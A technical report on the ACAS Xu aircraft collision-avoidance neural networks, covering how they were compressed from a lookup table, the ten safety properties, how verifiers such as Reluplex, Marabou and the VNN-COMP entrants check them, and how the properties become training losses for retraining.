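# Training the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks with property losses and checking them with Marabou and other verifiers

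## The advisory table, the 45 networks and their ten safety properties

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Every second, it uses measurements of a nearby aircraft (the intruder) to give the drone that carries it (the ownship) one of five advisories: clear of conflict (COC), weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. COC means the ownship can keep its course. Weak turns change the heading by 1.5 degrees per second, and strong turns by 3. The system belongs to the ACAS X family, which the US Federal Aviation Administration has sponsored as a successor to TCAS, the alerting system that large airliners must carry.

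The system uses a very large table of numbers to choose which advisory to issue. Researchers compressed an early version of that table into 45 small neural networks, and in 2017 a group that included some of them published ten safety properties for the networks. One property is that a network must not report COC when an intruder is straight ahead and closing. Verifiers are programs that try to prove that a property holds for every input in a region, or to find an input that breaks it. Researchers have since used them to show that many of the networks break at least one of the properties.

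Retraining is the obvious remedy. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. The loss can also include a penalty for violating a property. Can this training make the property provable without making the advisories worse? Preserving the advisories is the harder part, because a network that outputs a left turn in every situation never wrongly outputs "clear of conflict" but is useless.

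### How dynamic programming produced the table

TCAS selects its advisories through a large collection of hand-written rules. ACAS X replaces these rules with the output of an optimisation. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains the method using the vertical version of the system, which orders climbs and descents. The designers first describe an encounter as a Markov decision process, which consists of states (the positions and velocities of the two aircraft), actions (the advisories), the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a cost for each step. The cost is large for a near mid-air collision and small for issuing an advisory. Reversing an advisory also adds a cost. Because of these advisory costs, constant alerting is not the best policy.

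Dynamic programming solves this problem backwards. It starts at the moment of potential collision, where the cost of each state follows directly from whether the aircraft have collided. One step earlier, the expected cost of an action is its own cost plus the probability-weighted average cost of the states that may follow:

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the minimum over the next actions a′. The algorithm repeats this step backward in time until every state has an expected cost for every action. In flight, the system looks up the current state and issues the action with the lowest cost.

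A state in ACAS Xu has seven variables. Five describe the horizontal geometry, one is the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (τ), and one is the previous advisory, which allows the table to favour consistent advice. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a grid of 120 million points with five scores each, or 600 million numbers, which take up more than 2 GB. This table is already downsampled, to 1/180 the size of the one dynamic programming first produced. Modern hardware holds 2 GB easily, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, and Julian et al. estimated that older avionics would need a version under 120 MB. Simpler compression methods were too inaccurate. Decision trees of up to 100 MB changed the best advisory in over 6% of states.

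The networks have not replaced the table. In *Including intent in detect-and-avoid systems for remotely piloted aircraft systems*, Stroeve and Kroon (2025) describe the current ACAS Xu standard, which still relies on lookup tables totaling 5 GB. Results about the 45 networks therefore apply to a research prototype.

### Forty-five networks in place of one table

The first compressed version was a single network with about 600,000 parameters. It took up 2.4 MB, a thousandth of the table, but computing an advisory took 50 times as long as looking one up. Julian and colleagues recovered the speed by splitting the job. They fixed τ at one of nine values and the previous advisory at one of five, and trained a separate small network for each of the 45 combinations. Only one of the 45 has to run at any moment. Each takes the remaining five variables as inputs:

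| Input | Meaning | Unit | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance from ownship to intruder | feet | 0 to 60,760 |
| θ | direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | radians | −π to π |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | radians | −π to π |
| v_own | speed of the ownship | feet per second | 100 to 1,200 |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | feet per second | 0 to 1,200 |

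The ranges come from *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the ten properties and the first verifier able to handle networks of this size. Angles are measured counterclockwise, so a positive θ means the intruder is on the left.

Between the five inputs and the five output scores lie six hidden layers of 50 units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant, and applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

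ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

A positive sum passes through unchanged and a negative one becomes zero. The output layer computes weighted sums only. In any region of inputs where none of the 300 ReLUs switches between its two cases, the whole network is a linear function, and this is what gives a verifier something to work with. One such network has 13,305 parameters and occupies about 53 KB. (The 2018 compression paper describes layers of 45 units, so the networks that verifiers use must come from a different training run.)

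Each network is usually named N with two indices. The first index gives the previous advisory, in the order COC, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right. The second gives τ, from the list 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds. N2,3 is thus the network for a previous advisory of weak left and τ = 5 seconds. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) lists 50 seconds where Katz and colleagues list 40. The discrepancy does not affect the properties, which refer to the networks by index.

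In the published networks, each score is a cost, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The 2018 compression paper and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) use the opposite convention, in which the highest score is best. The two conventions differ only by a minus sign, but switching between them reverses the meaning of several properties. The rest of this report treats the lowest score as best.

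### The original training loss

Ordinary regression fits a network to the table by reducing the mean squared error between the five scores it predicts for each state and the five in the table. Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016) found in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that this gave accurate scores but unreliable advisories, because in many states the best and second-best advisories have nearly the same cost. Suppose the table gives COC a cost of 10.0 and weak left a cost of 10.3. Predictions of 10.2 and 10.1 are each off by only 0.2, but they make the network advise an unnecessary turn. Predictions of 9.8 and 10.5 have the same mean squared error and give the correct advisory.

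Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, has the opposite fault, since it trains a network to pick the right advisory but not to match the size of the scores. ACAS Xu needs those sizes because its sensors are noisy, so it averages scores over several weighted estimates of the true state. It also combines the scores from each intruder when there are several.

The solution was a lopsided version of squared error:

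L = Σ w_a · (ŷ_a − y_a)²

Here ŷ_a is the network's cost for advisory a, y_a is the table's cost, and the sum runs over the five advisories. The weight w_a is 4c when the network's cost for the best advisory is too high, c when its cost for any other advisory is too low, and 1 otherwise, where c is a constant above 1. The factor of four is there because every state has one best advisory and four worse ones. The remaining errors tend to lower the best advisory's cost and raise the others, which doesn't change the choice. The single large network kept 72–74% of the table's turn advisories when trained with plain squared error and 90–94% when trained with the asymmetric loss. With the asymmetric loss, the best advisory changed in about 2% of all states.

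This loss made the networks less responsive than the table to the "online costs" that ACAS Xu adds to the scores in flight, for example to stop a strong turn from ending too early. The loss widens the gap between the best advisory and the runner-up, which makes the choice harder to change. In the 2018 paper, Julian and colleagues dealt with this by adding the online costs before working out the best advisory.

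They also took one penalty out of the training data and added it back to the networks' output afterwards. The table applies this penalty to COC whenever the previous advisory was a turn and the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other if they flew straight on. At the edge of that region the COC score jumps by 15 or more, which a continuous function fits badly. In 10 million simulated encounters, the first set of 45 networks had a probability of near mid-air collision 25% above the table's. After both changes, the probability was slightly below the table's. The architecture stayed the same throughout, so the improvement came from the changes to the training objective.

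In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of the 45 networks with lookup tables. The advisories matched in 92–99% of the states where the table gives COC, but in only 57–70% of the states where it gives a turn. Some of that gap may arise because the networks were probably trained on a different table. The tables in the comparison hold nearly 90 million states for each previous advisory, or about 450 million in all, while the original neural-network compression work started from 120 million. The original training data are not public.

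### The ten properties

The training loss compares the network with the table at individual grid points, but a safety property covers a whole region of inputs, including the points between grid points. Katz and colleagues defined each of the ten properties by a box, which sets a range for every input, and a condition that the five scores must meet everywhere in the box.

| Property | Plain meaning | Condition on the scores | Networks |
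|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | Intruder distant and much slower: COC stays cheap | COC at most 1,500 | all 45 |
| φ2 | Same encounter: COC is never the worst option | COC not the highest | the 36 with a previous turn advisory |
| φ3 | Intruder dead ahead and approaching: no COC | COC not the lowest | all but N1,7, N1,8, N1,9 |
| φ4 | Intruder dead ahead, flying the same way but slower: no COC | COC not the lowest | all but N1,7, N1,8, N1,9 |
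| φ5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: turn hard right | strong right lowest | N1,1 |
| φ6 | Intruder far away: no alert | COC lowest | N1,1 |
| φ7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | neither strong turn lowest | N1,9 |
| φ8 | Large vertical separation after a weak left: continue or clear | weak left or COC lowest | N2,9 |
| φ9 | Intruder near, after a weak right: turn hard left | strong left lowest | N3,3 |
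| φ10 | Intruder far away, after a strong left: no alert | COC lowest | N4,5 |

Counting each network separately, this makes 171 pairs of property and network. φ1 to φ4 account for 165 of them, and most of the work on retraining concerns these four and especially φ2 and φ3. Written out, with the general input ranges filled in where the property sets no limit of its own, φ2 reads:

- Inputs: 55,947.691 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760; −π ≤ θ ≤ π; −π ≤ ψ ≤ π; 1,145 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 60.
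- Outputs: the score of COC is lower than at least one of the other four scores.

φ3 reads:

- Inputs: 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; 3.10 ≤ ψ ≤ π; 980 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200; 960 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200.
- Outputs: the score of COC is higher than at least one of the other four scores.

The φ3 box fills about one part in 40 million of the full input range, so random samples from the whole range would almost never land in it. In this box, the aircraft are no more than 1,800 feet apart and fly almost straight at each other at a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second. They would meet in less than a second, too soon for any turn at 3 degrees per second to help. φ3 tests whether a network is consistent in a situation where the right answer is beyond dispute.

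The φ2 box is far larger, about one part in 5,000, and its condition is far weaker. The intruder is more than nine nautical miles away and nearly stationary, but φ2 requires only that COC not have the highest score. The highest score is the worst, so this means that COC must not rank last. (If the highest score were the best, φ2 would ban COC.) Requiring the networks to advise COC would conflict with the system's design. Katz and colleagues explain that the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn advisory they may well recommend another turn even when the intruder is far off. φ2 applies to exactly those networks whose previous advisory was a turn.

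Most of these networks violate even the weak version, and Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable because of the same bias. A preference for repeating a left turn explains why COC ranks below that left turn, but not why it also ranks below a right turn. The table's COC penalty may explain the rest, since it applies only after a turn advisory, raises only the score of COC, and extends to large distances whenever the projected paths pass close together. If the published networks learned from scores that included this penalty, some violations of φ2 accurately reproduce the table, and retraining to remove them would make the networks match it less closely.

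Boniol and colleagues tested all ten properties on the tables themselves. They converted the tables into binary decision diagrams, an exact compressed form in which a program can check every grid point. φ3 and φ4 held for every previous advisory. φ1 and φ2 failed for three of the five (COC, strong left and strong right). φ5 and φ7 also failed for some previous advisories, but only for ones outside the scope that Katz and colleagues had given those properties. The failures of φ1 and φ2 are less certain, because both properties are conditions on scores, and the diagrams store only which advisory the table gives. Since the two properties also have identical results, the check probably used a substitute such as "the table advises COC", which is stricter than φ2. The results for φ3 and φ4 do not have this weakness, because COC has the lowest score exactly when the table advises it. For those two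 properties, a network can satisfy the property and agree perfectly with the table, at least at the grid points.

### Why the properties cannot replace training data

Only φ5, φ6, φ9 and φ10 specify the correct advisory, each for a single network. φ8 allows two advisories and φ7 allows three. φ3 and φ4 exclude COC but do not specify which way to turn. φ1 and φ2 exclude no advisory, since any of the five can have the lowest score while COC's score stays under 1,500 and is not the highest.

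Of the 45 networks, 43 could output the same five scores for every input and still satisfy every property that applies to them. If weak left has the lowest score and COC is somewhere in the middle, such a constant network satisfies φ1, φ2, φ3 and φ4 wherever they apply, as well as φ7 on N1,9 and φ8 on N2,9. For N3,3, making strong left the lowest score instead satisfies φ9 as well. The two exceptions are N1,1, which must advise strong right in one box and COC in another, and N4,5, which must advise COC for a distant intruder but not for one dead ahead.

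A loss made only of these properties would therefore be zero for some networks that are unfit for use in an aircraft. The table, or some substitute for it, has to supply the advisories, and each property can only correct them inside its box. Every retraining method has to balance the two, and a count of proved properties is nearly meaningless without a measure of agreement with the original advisories.

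### The four results of a verification query

To check a property, a verifier searches the box for an input at which the scores break the condition. For φ3, this would be an input at which COC has the lowest score. The search can end in four ways.

*Proved* means that none of the infinitely many points in the box violates the property for that one network. Papers often print this as UNSAT, because the query for a violation is unsatisfiable.

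*Violated* (SAT) means that the verifier found a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network on it. One counterexample is enough for this result, so it does not distinguish a network that fails in a tiny part of the box from one that fails everywhere in it.

*Timeout* means that the verifier reached its time limit without an answer, so the property may or may not hold. Timeouts are expected because verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues showed, and no known method is fast in every case.

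*Unknown* means that the verifier stopped before its time limit without an answer. This happens with methods that compute bounds on the outputs instead of searching exhaustively. If such a method establishes only that the COC score lies between 0.1 and 0.5 and every other score between 0.2 and 0.6, it cannot determine whether COC is ever the lowest. The property may be true even though the bounds are too loose to prove it.

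Even the results reported as proved are not quite certain, because Reluplex computes with floating-point numbers, which round. The software monitored the accumulated error and reset the calculation when the error grew too large. The Reluplex paper states that this raises confidence in the answers but does not guarantee them.

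## What Marabou and other verifiers decide about the original networks

Marabou is the successor to Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built and tested on the ACAS Xu networks. It began as a new implementation of Reluplex's procedure, but its developers have since replaced its core procedure, as *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes.

Both programs write the network and the violation as one set of constraints, then search for numbers that satisfy all of them.

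### Writing the query

Each ReLU has two variables, b for the weighted sum that goes in and f for the value that comes out. An ACAS Xu network has 600 ReLU variables, five inputs and five scores. The encoding relates them through 305 linear equations, one for each weighted sum, and 300 constraints of the form f = max(0, b). The property's box adds a lower and an upper limit for each input.

The last ingredient is the opposite of the property. φ2 fails when COC scores at least as high as every other advisory:

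y_COC ≥ y_WL and y_COC ≥ y_WR and y_COC ≥ y_SL and y_COC ≥ y_SR

(WL stands for weak left, SR for strong right, and so on.) All four inequalities must hold at once, so they can all be added to the constraints of a single query. φ3 and φ4 have the same form with the inequalities reversed. φ1 needs only the inequality y_COC > 1,500.

φ7 is more awkward, because a network can violate it in two ways: strong left is lowest, or strong right is lowest. A list of constraints can express "and" but not "or". The simplest way out is to run two queries, one for each strong turn, with four inequalities apiece. The property holds only if the verifier proves both, while a counterexample to either one refutes it.

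φ8 allows weak left or COC to be lowest. A violation means that one of the other three advisories scores below both of them, which makes three queries with two inequalities each:

- y_WR < y_WL and y_WR < y_COC
- y_SL < y_WL and y_SL < y_COC
- y_SR < y_WL and y_SR < y_COC

φ5, φ9 and φ10 each demand one particular advisory, so any of the other four could beat it, and each property needs four queries. φ6 needs eight, because its box comes in two pieces, one with the intruder to the left and one with it to the right.

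The alternative is to build the "or" into the network. The smaller of two numbers can itself be written with a ReLU:

min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b)

Two such units compute the lowest of the three forbidden scores in φ8, a third computes the lower of the two permitted ones, and a single inequality compares the results. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a worked example for MATLAB, uses this method for φ2, φ3, φ4, φ7 and φ8. It flips the sign of the scores first, so its formula computes a maximum. The method adds a few ReLUs for the verifier to handle.

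### Solving a query by hand

Without the ReLUs, the problem would be easy, because the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, handles thousands of linear constraints. Each ReLU, however, can be either active (b is at least zero and f = b) or inactive (b is at most zero and f = 0). Once every ReLU has a fixed case, only linear constraints remain, but 300 ReLUs allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰.

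Katz and colleagues tested five general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour limit. Two solved none, and two solved two each. The fifth, Gurobi, solved three almost immediately but ran out of time on every query that required it to consider separate cases. Reluplex solved all eight, each in 93 seconds or less.

Reluplex gains its speed by letting the ReLU constraints be wrong for a while. Katz and colleagues illustrate this on a network with one input x, two ReLUs and one output:

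b₁ = x, b₂ = −x, y = f₁ + f₂

This network computes the absolute value of x. Suppose the query asks whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex sets everything to zero and repairs one fault at a time:

| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | Remaining fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y, and f₁ with it | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ is not ReLU(b₁) |
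| Raise b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₁ is not x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₂ is not −x |
| Lower b₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | none |

Reluplex reaches the answer, x = 0.5, without having to choose a case for either ReLU. It splits the problem in two, one half for each case, only after it has repaired the same ReLU several times without success (five, in the ACAS Xu experiments).

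Proving that no violation exists takes a different kind of work. Take the property that y stays below 1.5 for every x between −1 and 1. It is true, since the absolute value of x is at most 1, but the verifier has to establish it. It starts with bounds. Both b₁ and b₂ lie between −1 and 1, so f₁ and f₂ lie between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. That leaves room for a violation, so the verifier splits on the first ReLU:

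- If it is active, x is at least 0. Then −x is at most 0, so the second ReLU must be inactive, and y = x, which is at most 1.
- If it is inactive, x is at most 0, the second ReLU must be active, and y = −x, which is again at most 1.

Neither half can reach 1.5, so the property is proved.

Fixing the first ReLU also fixed the second. Similarly, Katz and colleagues often found in the large networks that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs fixed all the others, which is why a problem with 10⁹⁰ combinations can be solved.

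Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2, so their sum y is at most 1. The first calculation gave a looser bound because it let both ReLUs equal 1 at the same time, which is impossible for any single x. The method known as DeepPoly or CROWN uses bounds that keep track of x in this way, and these bounds explain much of the progress since 2017.

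### How Marabou does it now

Marabou combines these ingredients in a loop:

1. It passes the input limits through all the constraints, removes the ReLUs whose case is already certain, and merges variables that are always equal.
2. It computes DeepPoly bounds for every layer. If these rule out a violation, this part of the search is finished.
3. Otherwise it looks for values that satisfy the linear constraints and break the ReLU constraints as little as possible. A ReLU constraint holds when either f or f − b is zero (and neither is negative), so the smaller of the two measures how badly it is broken. If the total over all ReLUs reaches zero, Marabou has found a counterexample.
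4. If the total stays above zero, Marabou splits on the ReLU that seems to affect it most, and returns to step 2 for each half.

The property is proved when every part of the search ends without a counterexample. Step 3 uses a procedure called DeepSoI, which replaced Reluplex's method of repairing one fault at a time. According to Wu and colleagues, DeepSoI consistently does better in experiments.

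Marabou can also split the input box into smaller boxes and check them in parallel. By default it does this only for networks with ten inputs or fewer. The ACAS Xu networks have five, which makes them unusually well suited to splitting. Halving a box in each of five dimensions gives 32 smaller boxes, while doing the same for an image with thousands of pixels would give far too many to check. The MathWorks example relies on input splitting alone. It computes bounds for up to 8,192 boxes at a time, sets aside the ones it can verify, searches the rest for counterexamples, and splits any that remain undecided.

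### The results, property by property

Reluplex tested each property on the networks for which Katz and colleagues defined it. The last column below shows what is now known from later verifiers.

| Property | Networks | Reluplex in 2017 | Hours | Now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timeouts | 110 | 45 proved |
| φ2 | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 | 2 proved, 34 violated |
| φ3 | 42 | 42 proved | 8 | 42 proved |
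| φ4 | 42 | 42 proved | 3 | 42 proved |
| φ5 | 1 | proved | 5 | proved |
| φ6 | 1 | proved | 50 | proved |
| φ7 | 1 | timeout | – | violated |
| φ8 | 1 | violated | 11 | violated |
| φ9 | 1 | proved | 28 | proved |
| φ10 | 1 | proved | 6 | proved |

The finished queries took about ten days of computing in total. φ1 alone needed 1.5 million splits.

Verifiers have since resolved all five timeouts, showing that the property holds in four cases and fails in one, so an old timeout on these networks is poor evidence of whether a property holds. The one that fails is φ7, whose box covers every position and heading in the general input range. φ7 is still slow to check, and MathWorks had to raise its limit from 150 rounds of cutting to 500 before its program found a counterexample.

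Removing φ2 violations may move a network away from the lookup table, but retraining to remove φ7 and φ8 violations should bring it closer. The φ8 counterexample was an input at which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues wrote that retraining would address it. φ7 looks similar, since the tables that Boniol and colleagues checked satisfy it for the previous advisory it covers.

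### Why papers count 34, 35 or 36 unsafe networks

Papers on retraining usually begin with a count of how many of the 45 networks are unsafe, but the counts differ. MathWorks's list of results for each network explains most of the differences.

MathWorks found counterexamples to φ2 for 34 of its 36 networks and hit its limit on the other two, N3,3 and N4,2. Its program ran the same 186 queries as an annual competition for verifiers, and found 47 violations in all. In the 2025 competition, three verifiers decided every query and also found exactly 47. Since MathWorks had already found that many elsewhere, N3,3 and N4,2 must satisfy φ2. (MathWorks prints a different range of intruder speeds for φ4 than Katz and colleagues do. If its program also uses that range, the match between the two totals is slightly weaker evidence.)

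Thirty-four networks violate φ2. N1,9 violates φ7, which brings the number of networks that violate at least one property to 35. N2,9 violates both φ2 and φ8, so there are 36 violations in total.

The 2017 results include some of the same numbers for a different reason. Reluplex reported 35 violations of φ2, and a violation of φ8 brings the total to 36. A paper that mentions "35 unsafe networks" may be repeating the Reluplex count for φ2 or counting networks with any violation. The extra φ2 violation was probably an error, which rounding or a small difference in the limits of the box could have caused. Four verifiers in the 2025 competition each proved 139 properties, which rules out a 35th violation of φ2.

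The count rises again if a paper follows the competition, which tests φ1 to φ4 on all 45 networks. This adds 15 queries to the original 171, and 11 of the 15 are violations. φ2 fails on N1,2 to N1,6, and φ3 and φ4 both fail on N1,7, N1,8 and N1,9. By this standard, 42 of the 45 networks are unsafe, all except N1,1, N3,3 and N4,2.

The three networks that fail φ3 and φ4 are the same three that Katz and colleagues left out. They cover situations in which no advisory is active and the aircraft have at least 60 seconds before they lose vertical separation. COC is a defensible answer there, even with an intruder directly ahead, so a retraining method that removes these violations may make the networks issue more unnecessary alerts. Two success rates may not be comparable if they cover different sets of queries.

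### What verifiers can decide in two minutes

In the VNN-COMP competition, the organisers run every verifier themselves on rented machines of equal cost, with the same network and property files. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ACAS Xu part had 186 queries with 116 seconds for each, so that the whole set would fit into six hours. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150.

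| Verifier | Proved | Violated | No correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| nnenum | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 139 | 46 | 1 |
| CORA | 137 | 46 | 3 |
| SobolBox | 118 | 43 | 25 |
| NNV | 71 | 39 | 76 |

The three leading verifiers use different methods. α,β-CROWN computes linear bounds on a graphics processor and splits the problem into smaller cases where the bounds are too loose. NeuralSAT records the contradictions it finds, as SAT solvers do, so that it doesn't reach the same one twice. nnenum propagates whole sets of inputs through the network layer by layer and doesn't need a graphics processor.

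Wu and colleagues report that Marabou came second overall in the 2023 competition and first among the verifiers that ran on CPUs. It did not take part in 2025. Its absence makes little difference to what is known about the original networks, but it means the complete set of answers comes from other verifiers.

Verifiers often solve individual queries in much less than the time limit. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists the time each verifier took on each query, and a group of these can be identified as φ3 queries from their place in the list. The verifiers that solved them took between about 1 and 28 seconds per query. Reluplex had averaged 11 minutes per network on φ3, on different hardware.

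Verifiers had decided every original ACAS Xu query by the time of the seventh competition, which *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) summarises. A retrained network has the same size and is checked against the same properties, so an "unknown" or "timeout" in a retraining study often reflects the choice of verifier and time limit more than the difficulty of the query. This is not always true, because retraining changes the weights and can make a network harder or easier to verify.

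SobolBox is closer to a falsifier than to a verifier. It tests points spread evenly through the box, then searches around the most extreme ones. When it finds no violation, it may report the property as proved, but this is only an informed guess, and one of its ACAS Xu answers was wrong. It found 43 of the 47 violations, so most of the unsafe networks must break their properties in places that a modest search can reach. This is encouraging for methods that retrain on sampled counterexamples. The four violations it did not find suggest that a few are easy to miss, and that a network that passes a sampling test may still be unsafe.

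### How much a proof is worth

Verifiers have bugs, so a report that no counterexample exists may be wrong. Another benchmark in the 2025 competition consisted of 50 queries with deliberately hidden counterexamples. NeuralSAT wrongly reported 12 of the properties as proved, and CORA did so for 18. The networks in that test were far larger than the ACAS Xu ones, but NeuralSAT is also one of the three verifiers with a perfect score on ACAS Xu.

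Marabou can support a proof with a certificate that a separate program checks. The method rests on a theorem about linear constraints, the Farkas lemma: if a set of them has no solution, some weighted sum of the equations contradicts the limits on the variables. The weights are the certificate. In the example above, the half of the search in which the first ReLU is active has three relevant equations:

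y − f₁ − f₂ = 0, f₁ − b₁ = 0, b₁ − x = 0

Adding them, each with weight 1, gives y − f₂ − x = 0. But a violation requires y to be at least 1.5, while x is at most 1 and f₂ is at most 0, so the left side would be at least 0.5, which is a contradiction. A checker needs only addition to confirm this. The limit on f₂ came from the second ReLU, so it needs a small separate justification. The full certificate is a tree that follows the splits, with one set of weights at the end of each branch. Reluplex took tens of thousands of splits per network for φ1, so its tree would be very large, but each step would be just as simple.

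When Wu and colleagues described Marabou, certificates did not yet work with some of its features, including parallel solving, and a formally verified checker was still under development. The competition does not require certificates, although Kaulen and colleagues name them as a long-term goal. For now, the main reason to trust the 139 proofs is that several independently written programs arrived at the same number.

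Rounding is a further source of doubt, and it enters in two places. The first is the verifier's own arithmetic. Reluplex reset its calculation whenever the accumulated error exceeded one millionth, and most of the experiments needed two resets or fewer. Exact arithmetic would have avoided the problem, but it is usually at least ten times slower. PyRAT instead widens its bounds to allow for rounding, according to its developers. It too proved 139 properties, which is the best available evidence that the ACAS Xu proofs do not result from rounding errors.

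Rounding also occurs when a computer runs the network, and different processors round differently. Most proofs ignore this and treat the network as an exact mathematical function. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another, so they scored the competition twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. The ACAS Xu results were the same both times. But if retraining stops as soon as the COC score is barely higher than another score, the property may be proved for the exact function and still fail on the aircraft's hardware.

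## How a safety property becomes a training loss

A verifier can show that a network breaks a property, but its answer gives no direction in which to change the network's weights. Training needs a number that shrinks as the violation shrinks. A property loss is such a number: it is positive when the outputs break the property and zero when they satisfy it. Retraining adds it to the prediction loss, which compares the network's outputs with the original advisories or scores:

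L = L_pred + λ · L_prop

The weight λ sets how much the property counts against the predictions.

The prediction loss uses labelled inputs from the whole input range. The property loss needs no labels, only inputs from the property's box. The simplest way to get them is to sample the box at random. The alternative is to look for the worst input in the box, as Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, propose. Their objective is, up to the way they write the weights:

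minimise L_pred + λ · max L_prop(x), with the maximum over all x in the box

Finding the exact maximum of the loss over the box is as hard as verification, so training uses projected gradient descent to approximate it. The search starts at a random point in the box and computes how the loss changes with each input. It takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves any input that has left its range back to the nearest limit, and repeats. Flinkow and colleagues tested this on a gliding drone's controller with six inputs, not on ACAS Xu. They used 50 steps from each of 80 starting points.

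Sampling and searching both give a point loss, meaning a property loss at individual inputs.

### Three translations of φ2

φ2 requires COC to score lower than at least one other advisory, which makes it an "or" of four comparisons:

y_COC < y_WL or y_COC < y_WR or y_COC < y_SL or y_COC < y_SR

Suppose the scores at some input in the box are COC 0.5, weak left 0.3, weak right 0.2, strong left 0.4 and strong right 0.1. The network advises strong right, which has the lowest score. COC has the highest, so φ2 fails. COC's score exceeds the other four by 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 respectively, and training has to close only one of these gaps.

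A differentiable logic is a rule that translates a logical formula into a function usable as a training loss. Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, give the comparison a ≤ b the penalty max(a − b, 0). Their logic, also called DL2, turns "and" into a sum of penalties and "or" into a product. A sum of penalties is zero only when all of them are zero, while a product is zero as soon as one factor is. For φ2 the loss is

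0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.0024

For a strict "<", DL2 adds a constant when the two scores are exactly equal, but the constant has no gradient, so it doesn't affect training. Mixing up the two rules would change the property. The gaps here sum to 1.0, and the sum reaches zero only when COC scores no higher than any other advisory, so a loss that used the sum would train the network to advise COC throughout the box.

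*ART* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) instead measures the distance to the safe set, which is how far the five scores, as a point in five-dimensional space, must move before the property holds. For a ≤ b, the Euclidean distance is max(a − b, 0)/√2, because the shortest route lowers a and raises b by the same amount. Conditions joined by "and" take the maximum of their distances, and those joined by "or" take the minimum. The smallest move that satisfies φ2 brings the scores for COC and strong left to 0.45, a distance of 0.1/√2, or about 0.071.

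When comparisons are joined by "and", the maximum can understate the true distance. If COC must have the lowest score and two other advisories each score 0.1 lower, the formula gives 0.071, but the scores have to move by 0.082 to satisfy both comparisons. The understatement does little harm because the formula still reaches zero only when every comparison holds.

Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, use a satisfaction function, which is negative when the outputs break the property and zero or positive when they satisfy it. "And" becomes a minimum and "or" a maximum, because here higher values are better. For φ2, the function is the highest of the other four scores minus the COC score:

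f = 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1

Retraining penalises only the negative part of f, max(0, −f), which is 0.1 here. This is the amount by which COC misses the nearest safe ranking. For φ2, it is always √2 times the distance to the safe set.

### Which scores receive a gradient

Training adjusts the weights by backpropagating the gradient of the loss through the five scores. The table shows how fast each loss changes as each score rises. Training lowers the scores with positive entries and raises those with negative ones.

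| Translation | Loss | COC | Weak left | Weak right | Strong left | Strong right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 product | 0.0024 | 0.050 | −0.012 | −0.008 | −0.024 | −0.006 |
| Distance to the safe set | 0.071 | 0.707 | 0 | 0 | −0.707 | 0 |
| Shortfall | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The gradients of the distance and shortfall losses affect only the scores for COC and strong left, the advisory whose score is closest to COC's. The DL2 gradient affects all five scores, and strong left more than the other turns, but it is much smaller.

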